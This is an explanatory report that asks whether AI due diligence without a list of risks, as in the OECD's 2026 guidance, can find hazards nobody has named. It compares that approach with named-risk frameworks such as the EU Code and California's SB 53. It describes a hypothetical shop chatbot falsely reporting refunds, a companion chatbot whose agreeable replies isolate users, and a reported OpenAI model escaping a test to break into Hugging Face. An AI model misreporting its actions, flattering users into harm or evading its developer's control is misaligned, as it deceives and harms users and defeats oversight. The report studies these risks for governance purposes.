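# Can due diligence without a list of risks find AI hazards that nobody has named?

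## What the question means and how an answer can be tested

Due diligence is a repeated procedure in which an organisation looks for harm it may cause, assesses and reduces that harm, and tracks and reports the results. The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, extends this procedure to companies that make or use AI, and deliberately does not specify which risks they should look for. Whether the procedure can find a hazard that nobody has yet named matters in practice because AI systems change quickly and some of their hazards are probably missing from every existing list. Most of the evidence comes from industries that faced new hazards long before the AI industry did.

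Until about 1960, engineers believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but the experimenters had used too little gas. Later trials with larger quantities showed that every hydrocarbon gas can explode outdoors, and that each has a "critical diameter", the smallest diameter at which a continuous detonation can occur. This example comes from *Black Swans*, a booklet on risk from Offshore Norge, the Norwegian oil and gas industry's association.

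A careful safety engineer assessing a gas plant in 1955 could have followed every step of a good procedure, consulted the best evidence of the day, and concluded that a leak outdoors cannot explode. A list of risks that included "outdoor explosion" might not have helped, since the engineer would have looked up the experiments and dismissed the risk. A habit of asking how the amount of gas in those experiments compared with a leak from a real plant might have helped. Does a procedure reliably lead engineers to ask that kind of question, or does it take an engineer who is unusually willing to question accepted evidence?

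### Hazard, risk, harm and the common cycle

Everyday speech blurs the differences between harm, hazard and risk. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, gives the usual engineering definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. At the gas plant, the gas is the hazard and workers' burns are the harm. The risk depends on how often pipes leak, how many people work near them, and whether those people can get away.

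OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, counts processes and activities as hazards, as well as substances, and a definition for AI needs to be that broad. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey of unsolved problems, includes among the sources of AI risk what a model can do (attack computer networks, for instance), what it tends to do (make things up), and how people have configured it and given others access to it. The survey reserves "hazard" for things harmful by nature, such as high voltage or a pathogen, and puts poor data and unclear lines of authority under the wider heading of "risk sources". That distinction matters little when the question is what a search finds. In this report, a model's tendency to deceive counts as a hazard even when the model isn't deceiving anyone.

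The OECD defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, which is closer to what an engineer would call a near miss. Engineers use "hazard" for whatever caused the near miss, and treat the near miss as a signal that the hazard exists.

ISO/IEC also say that "safe" properly means protected from *recognised* hazards, although the public tends to misunderstand it as protected from all hazards. A product can therefore be safe in this sense and still contain a hazard that nobody has recognised.

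Most due diligence procedures share one cycle, and ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known by its number, ISO 31000, has the standard version:

1. Scope: decide what the assessment covers and how much risk is acceptable.
2. Identify: find and describe the risks.
3. Analyse: work out causes, likelihood and consequences, and how well existing controls work.
4. Evaluate: compare the result with the criteria set at the start. "Do nothing further" is a permitted outcome.
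5. Treat: drop the activity, remove the source, make the harm less likely or less severe, or knowingly accept it.
6. Monitor: check whether the measures work and whether anything has changed, then go round again.

The organisation consults the people affected and keeps records throughout. Any organisation can use the standard, though ISO does not intend it for certification. A committee is now reviewing a draft third edition. The standard defines risk more loosely than engineers do, including the chance of unexpectedly good outcomes, but the cycle is the same. Due diligence as the OECD defines it also covers harm to other people and the environment, where ordinary risk management may consider only the company's own losses, and it extends beyond the company's operations to its suppliers and customers.

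Finding unnamed hazards depends almost entirely on the second step, risk identification, and the sixth, monitoring. If a team misses a hazard during identification, nobody estimates its likelihood or plans a treatment for it. Monitoring gives a second chance to find it, but the consequences are usually worse by then because the system is already in use.

### Three kinds of list

Arguments about whether to work "with a list" or "without a list" often go wrong because the word covers three different things.

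A list of harms names bad outcomes but not what might cause them. The OECD glossary's list has four entries: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of labour and intellectual-property law, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

A list of hazards names specific sources of harm, for example a particular toxic chemical or AI-enabled bioweapons. Many AI developers' safety frameworks contain such a list. Ziosi and colleagues describe these frameworks as concentrating on a few capabilities, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or automating AI research.

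In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process to get deviations such as no flow, more pressure or less cooling. The guidewords name neither outcomes nor sources, so the team has to imagine each deviation and say what would follow. Looser prompts work in a similar way. ISO advises assessors to consider, among other things, changes in the organisation's surroundings and indicators of emerging risks. It also lists the limits of available knowledge and the assessors' own assumptions and biases, two prompts that would have helped the engineer of 1955.

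A procedure "without a list" usually lacks only a list of hazards. The OECD guidance contains a list of harms and prompts about where to look, such as the kind of user, the source of the data and the political setting. It also refers companies to other frameworks, many of which name risks. The question is therefore whether a list of harms and a set of prompts will lead people to hazards they could not have named beforehand.

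The line between a prompt and a hazard is not sharp. One OECD prompt is that two AI systems, each harmless alone, can become more dangerous when they interact without guardrails. A company can use this prompt to decide where to look, but it also comes close to naming the hazard. Conversely, an entry as broad as "misuse" on a hazard list gives hardly more guidance than a guideword would. How much a finding shows about discovery therefore depends on how specific the prompts were. If a team finds a problem between interacting systems after reading the OECD prompt, its work is useful, but it is weaker evidence of discovery than if the team had found the same problem unprompted.

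Engineers have long used two approaches to assessing hazards. ISO/IEC has the drafters of a safety standard choose whether their committee will assess specific, known hazards on behalf of all users or the manufacturer will assess the hazards it identifies for itself.

### Three ways of being unnamed

"Nobody has named it" is ambiguous too. Aven (2015) separates three kinds of surprising extreme event in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, arguing that each needs different measures.

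Sometimes nobody has described the hazard. Offshore Norge's example is a new type of virus. Nobody can find such a hazard by reading. Someone has to encounter it, build an experiment that exposes it, or infer it.

A hazard can also be missing from an assessment even though other people know about it. Offshore Norge gives the example of a man called John who drinks from a container of water every day, until one day the liquid in it is poisonous. John had never thought of this possibility, but it would not surprise a toxicologist. Assessors can find such hazards through better reading or by talking to the right outsider.

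Sometimes assessors did think of the hazard but dismissed it as too unlikely to matter. The open-air gas explosion fits this category better than the unknown one, because people had run experiments on that possibility. Their mistake was to trust the results too much. Offshore Norge writes the probability of an event A as P(A | K), where K is the background knowledge of whoever is judging. A coin you have examined and a coin you have never seen both get a probability of one half for heads, but the first figure is based on strong knowledge and the second on almost none. For the gas explosion, P(A | K) was close to zero when K consisted of small experiments, and it rose when larger trials changed K. If an assessment records only the final probability, later readers can't tell how weak the knowledge behind it was.

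A second problem with dismissing unlikely accidents is that small probabilities add up. Suppose each operator judges an accident to have a probability of 1 in 10,000 on its own installation and ignores it. Across 100 such installations, the probability of at least one accident is about 1 in 100, which is too high to ignore. Each operator's decision was reasonable on its own, but together they leave the industry ignoring a risk it should address. The same calculation applies to an AI model that thousands of businesses deploy, but there one flaw in the model may show up in all of them at once.

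Specialists disagree about whether all three kinds of hazard should share one name. Aven calls them all black swans. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, would keep the term for hazards unknown to everyone, because they think the wider definition is misleading and encourages poor risk management. They have a point about the term, since a company that crossed a hazard off its list should not be able to call it unforeseeable later. All three kinds are still useful for testing a procedure, provided they are counted separately. A team that picks up a hazard from a published paper has shown that it keeps up with the literature, which is useful and which many teams fail to do, but this is no evidence that the team could have found the hazard before the paper existed.

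Which situation applies depends on the date of the assessment. Once one laboratory has described a strange behaviour in its model, that behaviour is no longer unknown to everyone, and any other laboratory that overlooks it a month later is in John's position.

### A test in four stages

Organisations fail at different points in the process, so four narrower questions work better for examining an accident file than "Did the procedure find the hazard?" They are close to ISO's principle that risk management should anticipate, detect, acknowledge and respond to change.

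- Did anyone record a signal, meaning an observation that could point to the hazard?
- Did anyone recognise it as a sign of a new kind of hazard?
- Did that person escalate it to somebody with the power to act?
- Did that somebody act before serious harm occurred?

Suppose a shop's customer-service chatbot begins telling some people that it has issued refunds when it has not. A clerk logs the complaints, which creates a recorded signal. If the clerk closes each one as a billing mix-up, the signal is on record but nobody has recognized the hazard. Recognition comes when an engineer reads forty of the complaints together and writes that the model is reporting actions it has not taken. Escalation happens when that note reaches the manager who can switch the chatbot off. In the final stage, the manager switches it off before customers have lost much money.

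Strictly, the hazard is found at the second stage, when someone interprets the signal. An organisation that logs complaints but never reads them has not found the hazard. If an employee recognises the hazard and warns a manager who ignores it, the organisation has found it, though customers do not benefit. The remedy therefore depends on which stage failed. Collecting more data will not help staff who already have the signal but cannot interpret it, nor will better interpretation help if managers ignore the warning.

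Each answer should also record who took the step (the company's own staff, a regulator, an outside researcher or a victim) and whether the procedure or chance led to it. If outsiders do most of the recognising, a company's internal procedure deserves less credit than one would assume from its paperwork. The procedure gets the credit if the shop requires an engineer to read all complaints every Friday, but not if the engineer learned of the problem only because a sister happened to be a customer. Many real cases fall in between, since a routine can lead a curious person to odd data without specifying what to look for. A sensible check is whether another competent person following the same written steps would probably have reached the same result.

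"Before serious harm" also should not be applied too strictly. Monitoring a product in use often reveals a hazard only through early injuries, and catching it after ten injuries is very different from catching it after ten thousand. Measuring how much harm had occurred when the hazard was recognized, and when someone acted on it, is more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether it was caught in time.

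### Two traps in reading the record

The first trap is hindsight, because investigators who go back through the files after a disaster nearly always find a warning. GARP's *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article from a professional association of risk managers, cites the global financial crisis and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as examples where warnings went largely unheeded. But investigators know which warning to look for, while people at the time had to pick it out from many others, most of which came to nothing.

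An invented example shows how hard it is to pick out new hazards. Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports a year, ten of which point to a truly new hazard. Good reviewers might flag nine of those ten and wrongly flag only 5 per cent of the rest. They would then have nine real warnings and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged reports would point to a new hazard. Someone who later picks out one of the nine and asks how anybody could have overlooked it is ignoring the 500 false warnings. A fair judgement has to consider all the reports, or at least roughly how many there were, and rest on what people knew at the time.

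The other trap is survivorship bias. When a team finds a hazard early and designs it out, there is no accident or inquiry, and the only trace may be a changed drawing or a line in meeting minutes. Failures produce long public reports, so historical evidence is biased against procedures that work. Many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that these may reflect what caught the public's attention more than what was most likely or most severe. A company may also keep quiet about a hazard it found in testing, or advertise it, depending on which makes the company look better.

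In principle, the best measure of a procedure is the number of new hazards it found divided by the number there were to find. Neither number is available, because many successes went unrecorded and some hazards remain unrecognised in working systems, where they have not yet hurt anyone. Leaving out those hazards makes a procedure look better than it is, which partly offsets the missing successes, but nobody knows by how much. An accident report can establish that a procedure missed a particular hazard, and sometimes at which of the four stages, but not how often such procedures miss hazards.

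## The case for a process without a list of risks

The most developed version of this view is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the OECD published on 19 February 2026. All OECD member countries, the EU and 17 other governments back it, according to the OECD's launch announcement. The guidance is voluntary and covers companies that supply data, computing power or money to AI projects, companies that build and run AI systems, and ordinary businesses that use them. Under the guidance, a chip maker, a chatbot developer and a bank should all follow the same six steps.

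The OECD says it left out a list of risks because it takes "a risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen". It expects each company to work out its own priorities, including risks that no existing framework mentions. Critics wanted the guidance to spell out the risks, a complaint that appears in OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does name some risks.

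Calling the document "evergreen" means that its text should not go out of date. That is a weaker claim than saying that companies using it will find hazards nobody has named. A fire drill from 1980 may still work today without ever having revealed a new cause of fire. Supporters of the open process need the stronger claim too, and the OECD comes close to making it. It expects companies that develop new technology to anticipate harm, and in Step 4 it asks them to look for risks that earlier rounds missed.

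### From human rights to AI

The approach began in human rights policy. Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, had to decide which rights companies should answer for. Some of the people he consulted wanted a limited list. In *Protect, Respect and Remedy*, Ruggie (2008) rejected this, arguing that a business can affect virtually any recognised right and that a limited list would "almost certainly miss one or more rights" that mattered in a particular case. He had some evidence from his team's review of 320 cases of alleged corporate abuse across all regions and industries, where the rights at stake were as different as privacy, education, social security and a fair trial.

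He proposed due diligence in place of the list. A company should consider the country it works in, the effects of its own activities there, and any abuse it might contribute to through suppliers, partners or governments. The United Nations expanded this procedure in its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which call for periodic review of all human rights because situations change. The OECD's 2018 guidance on responsible business conduct set out a similar six-step procedure that also covers subjects such as labour, the environment and corruption. The 2026 guidance applies those steps to AI.

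Ruggie could reject the short list because companies had a longer one to use. He told them to check their conduct, at a minimum, against the International Bill of Human Rights and the core conventions of the International Labour Organization. These documents list what people can lose, so they also work as lists of harms. AI companies can use them too, but nobody has a comparably complete list of AI hazards. That strengthens the argument that any short list will miss something, but it also leaves AI companies with less guidance. A company that goes through every recognised right will reach privacy and family life, but it won't learn from either entry what a chatbot might do to them.

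### The six steps

The OECD intends companies to carry out the steps at the same time and repeatedly:

1. Embed: adopt policies, give senior managers and the board responsibility, set thresholds for low, medium and high risk, and open channels through which staff can raise concerns.
2. Identify and assess: find actual and potential harms and decide which matter most.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate: stop causing harm, and reduce the chance of future harm.
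4. Track: check whether the measures work and what earlier rounds overlooked.
5. Communicate: publish the risks found, the action taken and the results.
6. Remedy: restore people to the position they would have been in without the harm, or compensate them.

Step 2 starts with scoping, in which a developer keeps an up-to-date register of its AI systems and collects information about their risks. The information comes from sources inside the company (incident monitoring, oversight bodies and staff) and outside it (regulators, court cases, trade unions, public incident databases, complaint procedures and the communities at risk). The OECD's prompts include whether an AI system is competent at its task, whether the science behind it is valid, and how people might misuse it.

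Few companies can examine every system closely, so the OECD suggests a short questionnaire for each new one. Any system that shows signs of high risk then gets a fuller assessment. The OECD calls this an "escalation system", and a company can use it to escalate a whole product before anyone has recognised a hazard in it. To help companies spot high-risk systems, the guidance includes a box of examples from other frameworks, such as AI for recruitment, policing, asylum decisions and critical infrastructure.

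The in-depth assessment begins with the areas that look most significant. Assessors review test results, check that the testing tools work, and look at how people will use and oversee the system's output. They consult users, outside specialists and people the system may affect, and may invite some of them to take part in tests. They also work out how the company is involved in each harm. In one of the OECD's scenarios, a company developing a skin-cancer detector buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers' mental health suffers from viewing graphic pictures. The developer is directly linked to that harm, though it did not cause it. If it keeps buying the images and does nothing about the harm, it may come to contribute to it.

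The company then ranks the risks it has found by severity and likelihood. Severity has three parts: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (how hard it is to put right). A biased welfare system that cuts off thousands of families scores high on scope, and a chatbot that recommends self-harm to one user does so on irremediability. The OECD's examples for likelihood include a chatbot that 20 per cent of users have reported for violent content. The company deals with the most significant risks first and then moves down the ranking.

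### Why leave the list out

The OECD's own timetable is good evidence that lists of hazards go out of date. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, OECD working parties were discussing a draft report on AI companies and their responsibilities, which the guidance later drew on. The responsible committees approved the final guidance more than three years later, on 26 January 2026. A list written at the start of that period would have predated most people's first conversation with a chatbot, and changing it would have meant going back to dozens of governments. The OECD plans to put its updates on new frameworks and uses in an online tool instead. This is a strong reason to keep a list out of a slow intergovernmental text, but a much weaker reason for a company to work without one, since a company can revise its own list in an afternoon.

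Companies also differ too much for one list to suit them all. In a 2012 guide to the Guiding Principles, the United Nations describes a business that keeps employees at work until late at night in an unsafe area, where some of the women are attacked on their way home. A general list of workplace hazards probably wouldn't include the closing time, which is dangerous only because of the streets outside. Somebody has to think about this workplace in this neighbourhood to find the hazard. AI systems vary at least as much in where and how people use them.

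Supporters also argue that lists encourage box-ticking. A manager given twelve risks to assess has little reason to look for a thirteenth, which would only make more work. The OECD warns companies not to treat even its practical examples as an exhaustive checklist, and it recommends policies that foster critical thinking. But people can tick off the steps of a procedure too. Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, counts sixteen practical examples under one part of Step 1, and "stakeholders consulted: yes" is as easy to write as "toxicity tested: yes". The OECD does not compare companies that worked from a list with companies that did not, so this argument rests on a plausible guess about how managers behave.

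The best argument that due diligence can find unnamed hazards without a list is that affected people know things the experts do not. The United Nations gives the example of a company that damages land belonging to an indigenous community. Because nobody farms the land, the company sees a minor property matter that money can settle, while the community sees damage to its culture and beliefs. In another example, managers change a factory's shift hours for sensible reasons and make work much harder for women with young children. Companies often discover such problems only by talking to the people affected. No list can replace those conversations, although a company with a list can have them too. In both examples, the affected people could describe the harm as soon as someone asked. It is harder to say whether consultation works when people have not noticed the harm themselves.

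### A chatbot that slowly isolates its users

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot to adults who live alone. The developers trained it on users' ratings, and users rate agreeable replies highly. One evening a user called Maria writes that she is tired and might skip a friend's dinner. The chatbot replies that a quiet night in sounds lovely. Nobody would object to that message, but after eight months of similar evenings, Maria and 4,000 other users have stopped going out. Suppose also that nobody has yet described this effect, although reports of delusions among chatbot users have made related harms familiar.

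The company could make the hazard harder to see as early as Step 1. If it defines its risk thresholds only by injuries and offensive messages, isolation will never cross them. If managers earn bonuses for minutes of use, the evenings Maria spends using the product will count as success. The OECD does recommend staff incentives that fit the company's policies on responsible conduct, which would help if the company applied them to the product team.

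In Step 2 the questionnaire would send the chatbot forward for in-depth assessment, because the OECD's box of high-risk uses includes companionship, "particularly involving minors or other vulnerable individuals". But the box lists only the use, so the assessors would have to find the hazards themselves. They would read about hazards that other people had described, such as advice to self-harm, and test individual conversations for those. Maria's conversations would pass. The OECD also recommends reviewing studies with human subjects "where relevant to the risk", but nobody has yet identified the risk that would make a long study of users' friendships relevant. Interviews might do better, depending on whom the company asked and when. Maria would praise the product in her second week, but her sister could probably describe the hazard in the eighth month.

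Now suppose the company sells the same chatbot as a language tutor, and lonely customers start using it for companionship. On the questionnaire, the company gives the product's purpose as vocabulary practice. The education entry in the OECD's box covers matters such as exam scoring and access to courses, so the company would probably class the tutor as low risk and stop there. Consultation might not catch the mistake either. The OECD accepts that very large companies may have hundreds of AI systems, and that consultation on a specific product may be practical only in certain high-risk contexts.

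Some of the measures in Step 3 could reduce the harm even if nobody knew about it. For example, the OECD mentions limits on how many outputs a user can generate. A company that introduced such a limit to prevent misuse would also shorten Maria's evening sessions. General precautions like this work whether or not anyone has thought of the particular harm. Gradual release also helps by keeping the number of users small while evidence comes in, but it would fail here if each stage lasted a month, since the effect takes eight months.

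The company's best chance to find the hazard comes in Step 4, when it asks whether "previously undetected risks exist". By then some relatives will have written in. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a complaint need not allege a human rights abuse, and companies should study complaints for patterns that point to wider problems. So if Maria's brother cancels her subscription because she no longer comes to Sunday lunch, that is a useful signal. If one in 200 of the affected families writes, the company receives 20 letters. Somebody has to read them together to see the pattern, as with the shop chatbot's false refunds.

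But suppose the complaints form offers four categories: billing, technical fault, offensive content and other. Staff will file most of the letters under "billing" because they ask for a cancellation, and nobody will read them together. The company has no official list of hazards, but its drop-down menu has the same effect as one. This hazard is also harder to find through complaints because the users in the worst condition have the fewest friends left to complain for them.

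Step 5 could help if the company published figures on how long people spend with the chatbot, because an outside researcher might notice what the staff had missed. But the OECD allows for commercial confidentiality, and a company might well regard those figures as a trade secret. Step 6 applies only after somebody has made a claim. That claim may be the first clear description of the hazard, and the company can use it in the next round of assessment, but the company cannot easily give Maria back the friendships that lapsed over a year.

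The first three steps would therefore probably miss the isolation, and the fourth might catch it after months of use. If the open process finds this hazard, it will be mainly because someone listened to complaints and recognised what they had in common, rather than because anyone predicted it.

### How far the OECD's wording supports the argument

Some of the guidance's wording fits poorly with a search for unknown hazards. The first method the OECD suggests for developers is "desk research and consultation", and desk research can find only what somebody has already written down. Incident databases and court cases have much the same limit. Reading is still the easiest way to find hazards that other people already know about, and complaints, incident monitoring and conversations with communities at risk also contain raw observations that nobody has interpreted yet. But this means the search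 for new hazards depends on a few items in a long list of sources, and a company in a hurry can fill its file from the others.

The OECD also asks companies to consider "known or reasonably foreseeable" circumstances of use and misuse, both in the scoping step and when explaining how to set priorities. When it tells companies to move on to less significant harms, it again means "foreseeable" ones. A cautious lawyer could read this as permission to ignore everything else. But according to the 2012 guide from the United Nations, if a company could not reasonably have foreseen an abuse, people will judge it by how well and how quickly it responds, and ignorance may not excuse a company that would have learned of the risk through due diligence. More hazards therefore become foreseeable as the search goes on. Once 20 letters about missed lunches are in the file, the company can hardly call isolation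 unforeseeable. This is a fair way to assign blame, though some hazards will still come to light only after they have hurt people.

Ranking causes a more practical problem, because an unnamed hazard has no likelihood estimate and so cannot be ranked. Even before the ranking, the in-depth assessment begins with the areas that already look most significant, so the company searches hardest where it expects to find harm. The United Nations holds that a low probability does not offset a high severity. Putting severity first in this way would help with a hazard like the open-air gas explosion, which people had described and dismissed, but nobody can judge the severity of a hazard that has not been described.

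A better reply from defenders is that a company can rank its products by exposure without knowing what is wrong with them. It can assess how many people use a product, for how long, how vulnerable they are and how easily they could stop. A product that lonely people use for three hours a day deserves a close look whatever the problem turns out to be. The OECD asks companies to identify "areas" where risk is greatest, and that wording leaves room for ranking by exposure. Such a ranking would even have picked out the language tutor, if the company had looked at hours of use rather than relying on the stated purpose.

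Finally, the OECD's guidance is agnostic about risks, yet it contains a box of high-risk uses. The OECD presents these as examples, drawn from sources that include the EU's AI Act and a G7 code of conduct. Most only suggest where to look, though the entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks comes close to naming a hazard. The companion chatbot got a proper assessment because of the box, but the language tutor would have passed without one. A company that copies the box into a questionnaire will have a list that goes out of date like any other. The six steps can fairly be called "evergreen", but companies will have to keep revising the box as people find new uses for AI.

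## The case for naming risks in advance, and for combining a list with open search

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that monitors how companies apply OECD standards, spent two years pressing for stronger wording in the AI guidance and was disappointed with the result. It complains that the OECD neither lists nor illustrates the range of harm AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society. It also objects that the guidance leaves out governments, which use AI and sometimes misuse it.

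OECD Watch still recommends the guidance because it values the six steps and the emphasis on consulting affected people. It also wants a list of risks, probably because a list would help civil society groups bring complaints against companies. A union that objects to an AI scheduling system has an easier time if an official document already names unpredictable hours as a harm. Otherwise, the union first has to argue that unpredictable hours are a harm.

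OECD Watch mostly asks for a longer list of harms. The case for listing hazards is different, and depends on what an organisation can do with a hazard once it is named.

### Owners, tests and budgets

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, proposes a "risk owner" for each risk. This is one person who is personally responsible for managing it. A company can make an employee responsible for the risk that its model helps someone attack a power grid, and ask her a year later what she did about it. If it makes her responsible for risks nobody has thought of, it will struggle to tell whether a year without incidents was due to her work or to luck.

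A company can also test for a named risk. In the procedure Campos and colleagues set out, the company first states how much risk it will tolerate, for example a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then work out which tasks a model would have to master before it made such damage much more likely, and those tasks become the test. A second measure tracks how well the safeguards work. If the model passes the threshold on the test, the safeguards must reach a matching threshold, or development stops.

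Suppose the experts judge that a model able to do 30 out of 50 hacking tasks would create a 40 per cent yearly chance of such damage without safeguards. The safeguards must then cut that chance by three quarters to bring it down to 10 per cent. A company that has fixed any two of capability, safeguards and tolerated risk can work out the third. But it cannot start this calculation without specifying the damage.

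Companies tend to spend money on hazards they can test for, and few managers would approve major safeguards against a hazard nobody could describe. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development even if the company has no plans to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached that threshold for hacking, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this in September. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company paused about two weeks of training and made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20 per cent more computing.

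The threshold was only one reason for the spending. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring this model because the company had underestimated its abilities. Hacking was already a named risk, with thresholds and a group of senior staff to advise on it. As with the open-air gas explosion, people knew of the hazard but judged the particular case too mild to worry about.

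### Auditing and omission

Outsiders can check work on a named risk more easily than an open search. An auditor can ask whether a company tested if its model helps people make nerve agents, and can request the results. It is much harder to establish whether the company looked hard enough for risks nobody knows about. Shared wording also helps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, uses passages from the EU's Code of Practice as its standard.

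A compulsory list also makes it harder to leave a risk out without anyone noticing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study of twelve companies, found that most gave little or no explanation for excluding particular risks. Cohere, which was unusually open, excluded nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, on the grounds that research into their likelihood was still immature. Under the SaferAI proposal by Campos and colleagues, a company could drop a known risk only if scientists agreed that it was negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, so thin evidence would not justify leaving it out.

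The strongest argument for lists is that companies are selective about which hazards they test for. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a finding that fewer than half of the AI firms in one review reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism. Those hazards were well known, but an open procedure that lets each company set its own priorities does little about known hazards that some companies would rather not test for.

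### California's short list

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, writes a short list of risks into law. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be a foreseeable one that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

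Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A vague promise to look for unknown risks would be especially hard to enforce.

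The law leaves some room for unnamed hazards, because "evades control" covers any method of escape, including one that nobody has imagined. But it would not cover Maria's companion chatbot, which did not build a weapon, commit a crime or escape. Even if dozens of its isolated users died as a result, their deaths would hardly count as a single incident.

### Why a list can mislead

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, review methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and warn that a classification of risks will most likely miss some. Ziosi and colleagues summarise the warning by saying that such classifications "may convey a misleading sense of completeness". Official lists can mislead in the same way, as US lists of dangerous chemicals did by leaving out many reactive ones.

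Despite this warning, Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend classifications because people can see the gaps in a well-built one, which matters for finding hazards nobody has named. They want companies to keep at least two classifications of catastrophic risks, because one will miss things, and to review them every three to six months.

One of their examples is a table by researchers at Google DeepMind. Its columns give the technical reason an AI system pursues the wrong goal: its developers specified the goal badly, it learned the wrong goal from good training, or both. Its rows give the route to catastrophe, either one system seeking power or several systems interacting. Published scenarios fill four of the six cells, and the other two contain question marks. These prompt readers to ask, for example, how several systems that had each learned slightly wrong goals might do great damage together.

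Another example uses a general classification of catastrophes that sorts them by what breaks down, how the failure spreads and why nobody prevents it. Its original version mentions AI only as a weapon. Combining the headings "food chains" and "cognitive biases" produces a new scenario, in which food supplies collapse because people have handed them over to automated systems that they trust too much. The headings work here like the guidewords in a HAZOP study. They can only suggest combinations of what is already in the table, so a hazard that needs a new column will not show up as a gap.

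Public collections of AI risks also now run to more than a thousand entries, far too many for a company to give each one an owner and a test. A company that works from such a collection has to shorten it, and then depends on the judgement of whoever decides what to cut.

### Hugging Face's objection

A list may also prioritize the wrong risks. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) argues this about the first draft of the EU's Code, which named six risks. Three of them assumed malicious users. Of the other three, Hugging Face called loss of control speculative and not clearly defined, and said the automation of AI research was not a risk in itself. It thought hacking and large-scale discrimination had better support.

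Hugging Face was more worried about ordinary commercial systems failing on a large scale. AI-written code might cause a worldwide computer outage, or a model that summarises people's histories for a welfare office might get them wrong. It expected the list to draw companies' effort towards remote risks and leave these ones under-resourced. It also suspected that the drafters had chosen the list's categories because the largest developers already had policies on them. Hugging Face has an interest in the outcome because it speaks for small and open-source developers, who would find the rules expensive. It gives no figures on how companies divide their safety budgets, so it remains unclear whether naming a risk takes money from other safety work or brings in new money.

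The final Code names four risks. The drafters kept loss of control on the compulsory list but dropped discrimination, even though Hugging Face considered discrimination one of the two better-grounded risks. A compulsory list prevents companies from quietly leaving out a risk, but the people who negotiate the list can still do so. Hugging Face proposed another list, arranged by how harm comes about, so it mainly disagreed about which risks to name.

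Its case against listing loss of control has since been weakened. In July 2026, OpenAI's model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face itself. If the EU had waited for solid evidence before naming this risk, the break-in would have been that evidence. This supports naming some hazards while they are still speculative, though it doesn't help anyone decide which ones.

### How the EU Code combines the two

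The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning very large-scale ones. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how. Companies need not sign it, but CSET explains that regulators will presume a signatory complies with the law if it follows the Code. The rules on identifying risks are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. In outline, a developer works through these steps:

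1. Compile candidates. The developer lists risks that its model could create, starting from five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on research, on incidents and near misses, and on information from the EU's AI Office.
2. Analyse them. It considers how fast each risk could develop, how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It also goes through 37 possible sources of risk, from a model's ability to deceive to the number of people who use it.
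3. Select. It keeps the candidates that count as systemic.
4. Add the specified risks. Whatever the search finds, the developer must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
5. Write scenarios showing how each risk on the resulting list could come about.
6. Test the model for each risk, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
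7. Decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, the developer must reduce them before going ahead.

Measure 2.1 of the Code contains the first four steps. It sets a minimum that companies cannot negotiate away and also requires them to look further. Suppose the company that makes Maria's chatbot licenses its model from a developer that has signed the Code. In the first step, the developer has to draw on a set of examples that includes public mental health, so isolation could well reach the list of candidates.

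The third step of the open search might then exclude the risk. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", roughly capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but older chatbots could isolate their users just as well. A cautious assessor might try to fit the case under harmful manipulation, but the Code describes that as a "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, and nobody at the company has a strategy to isolate people.

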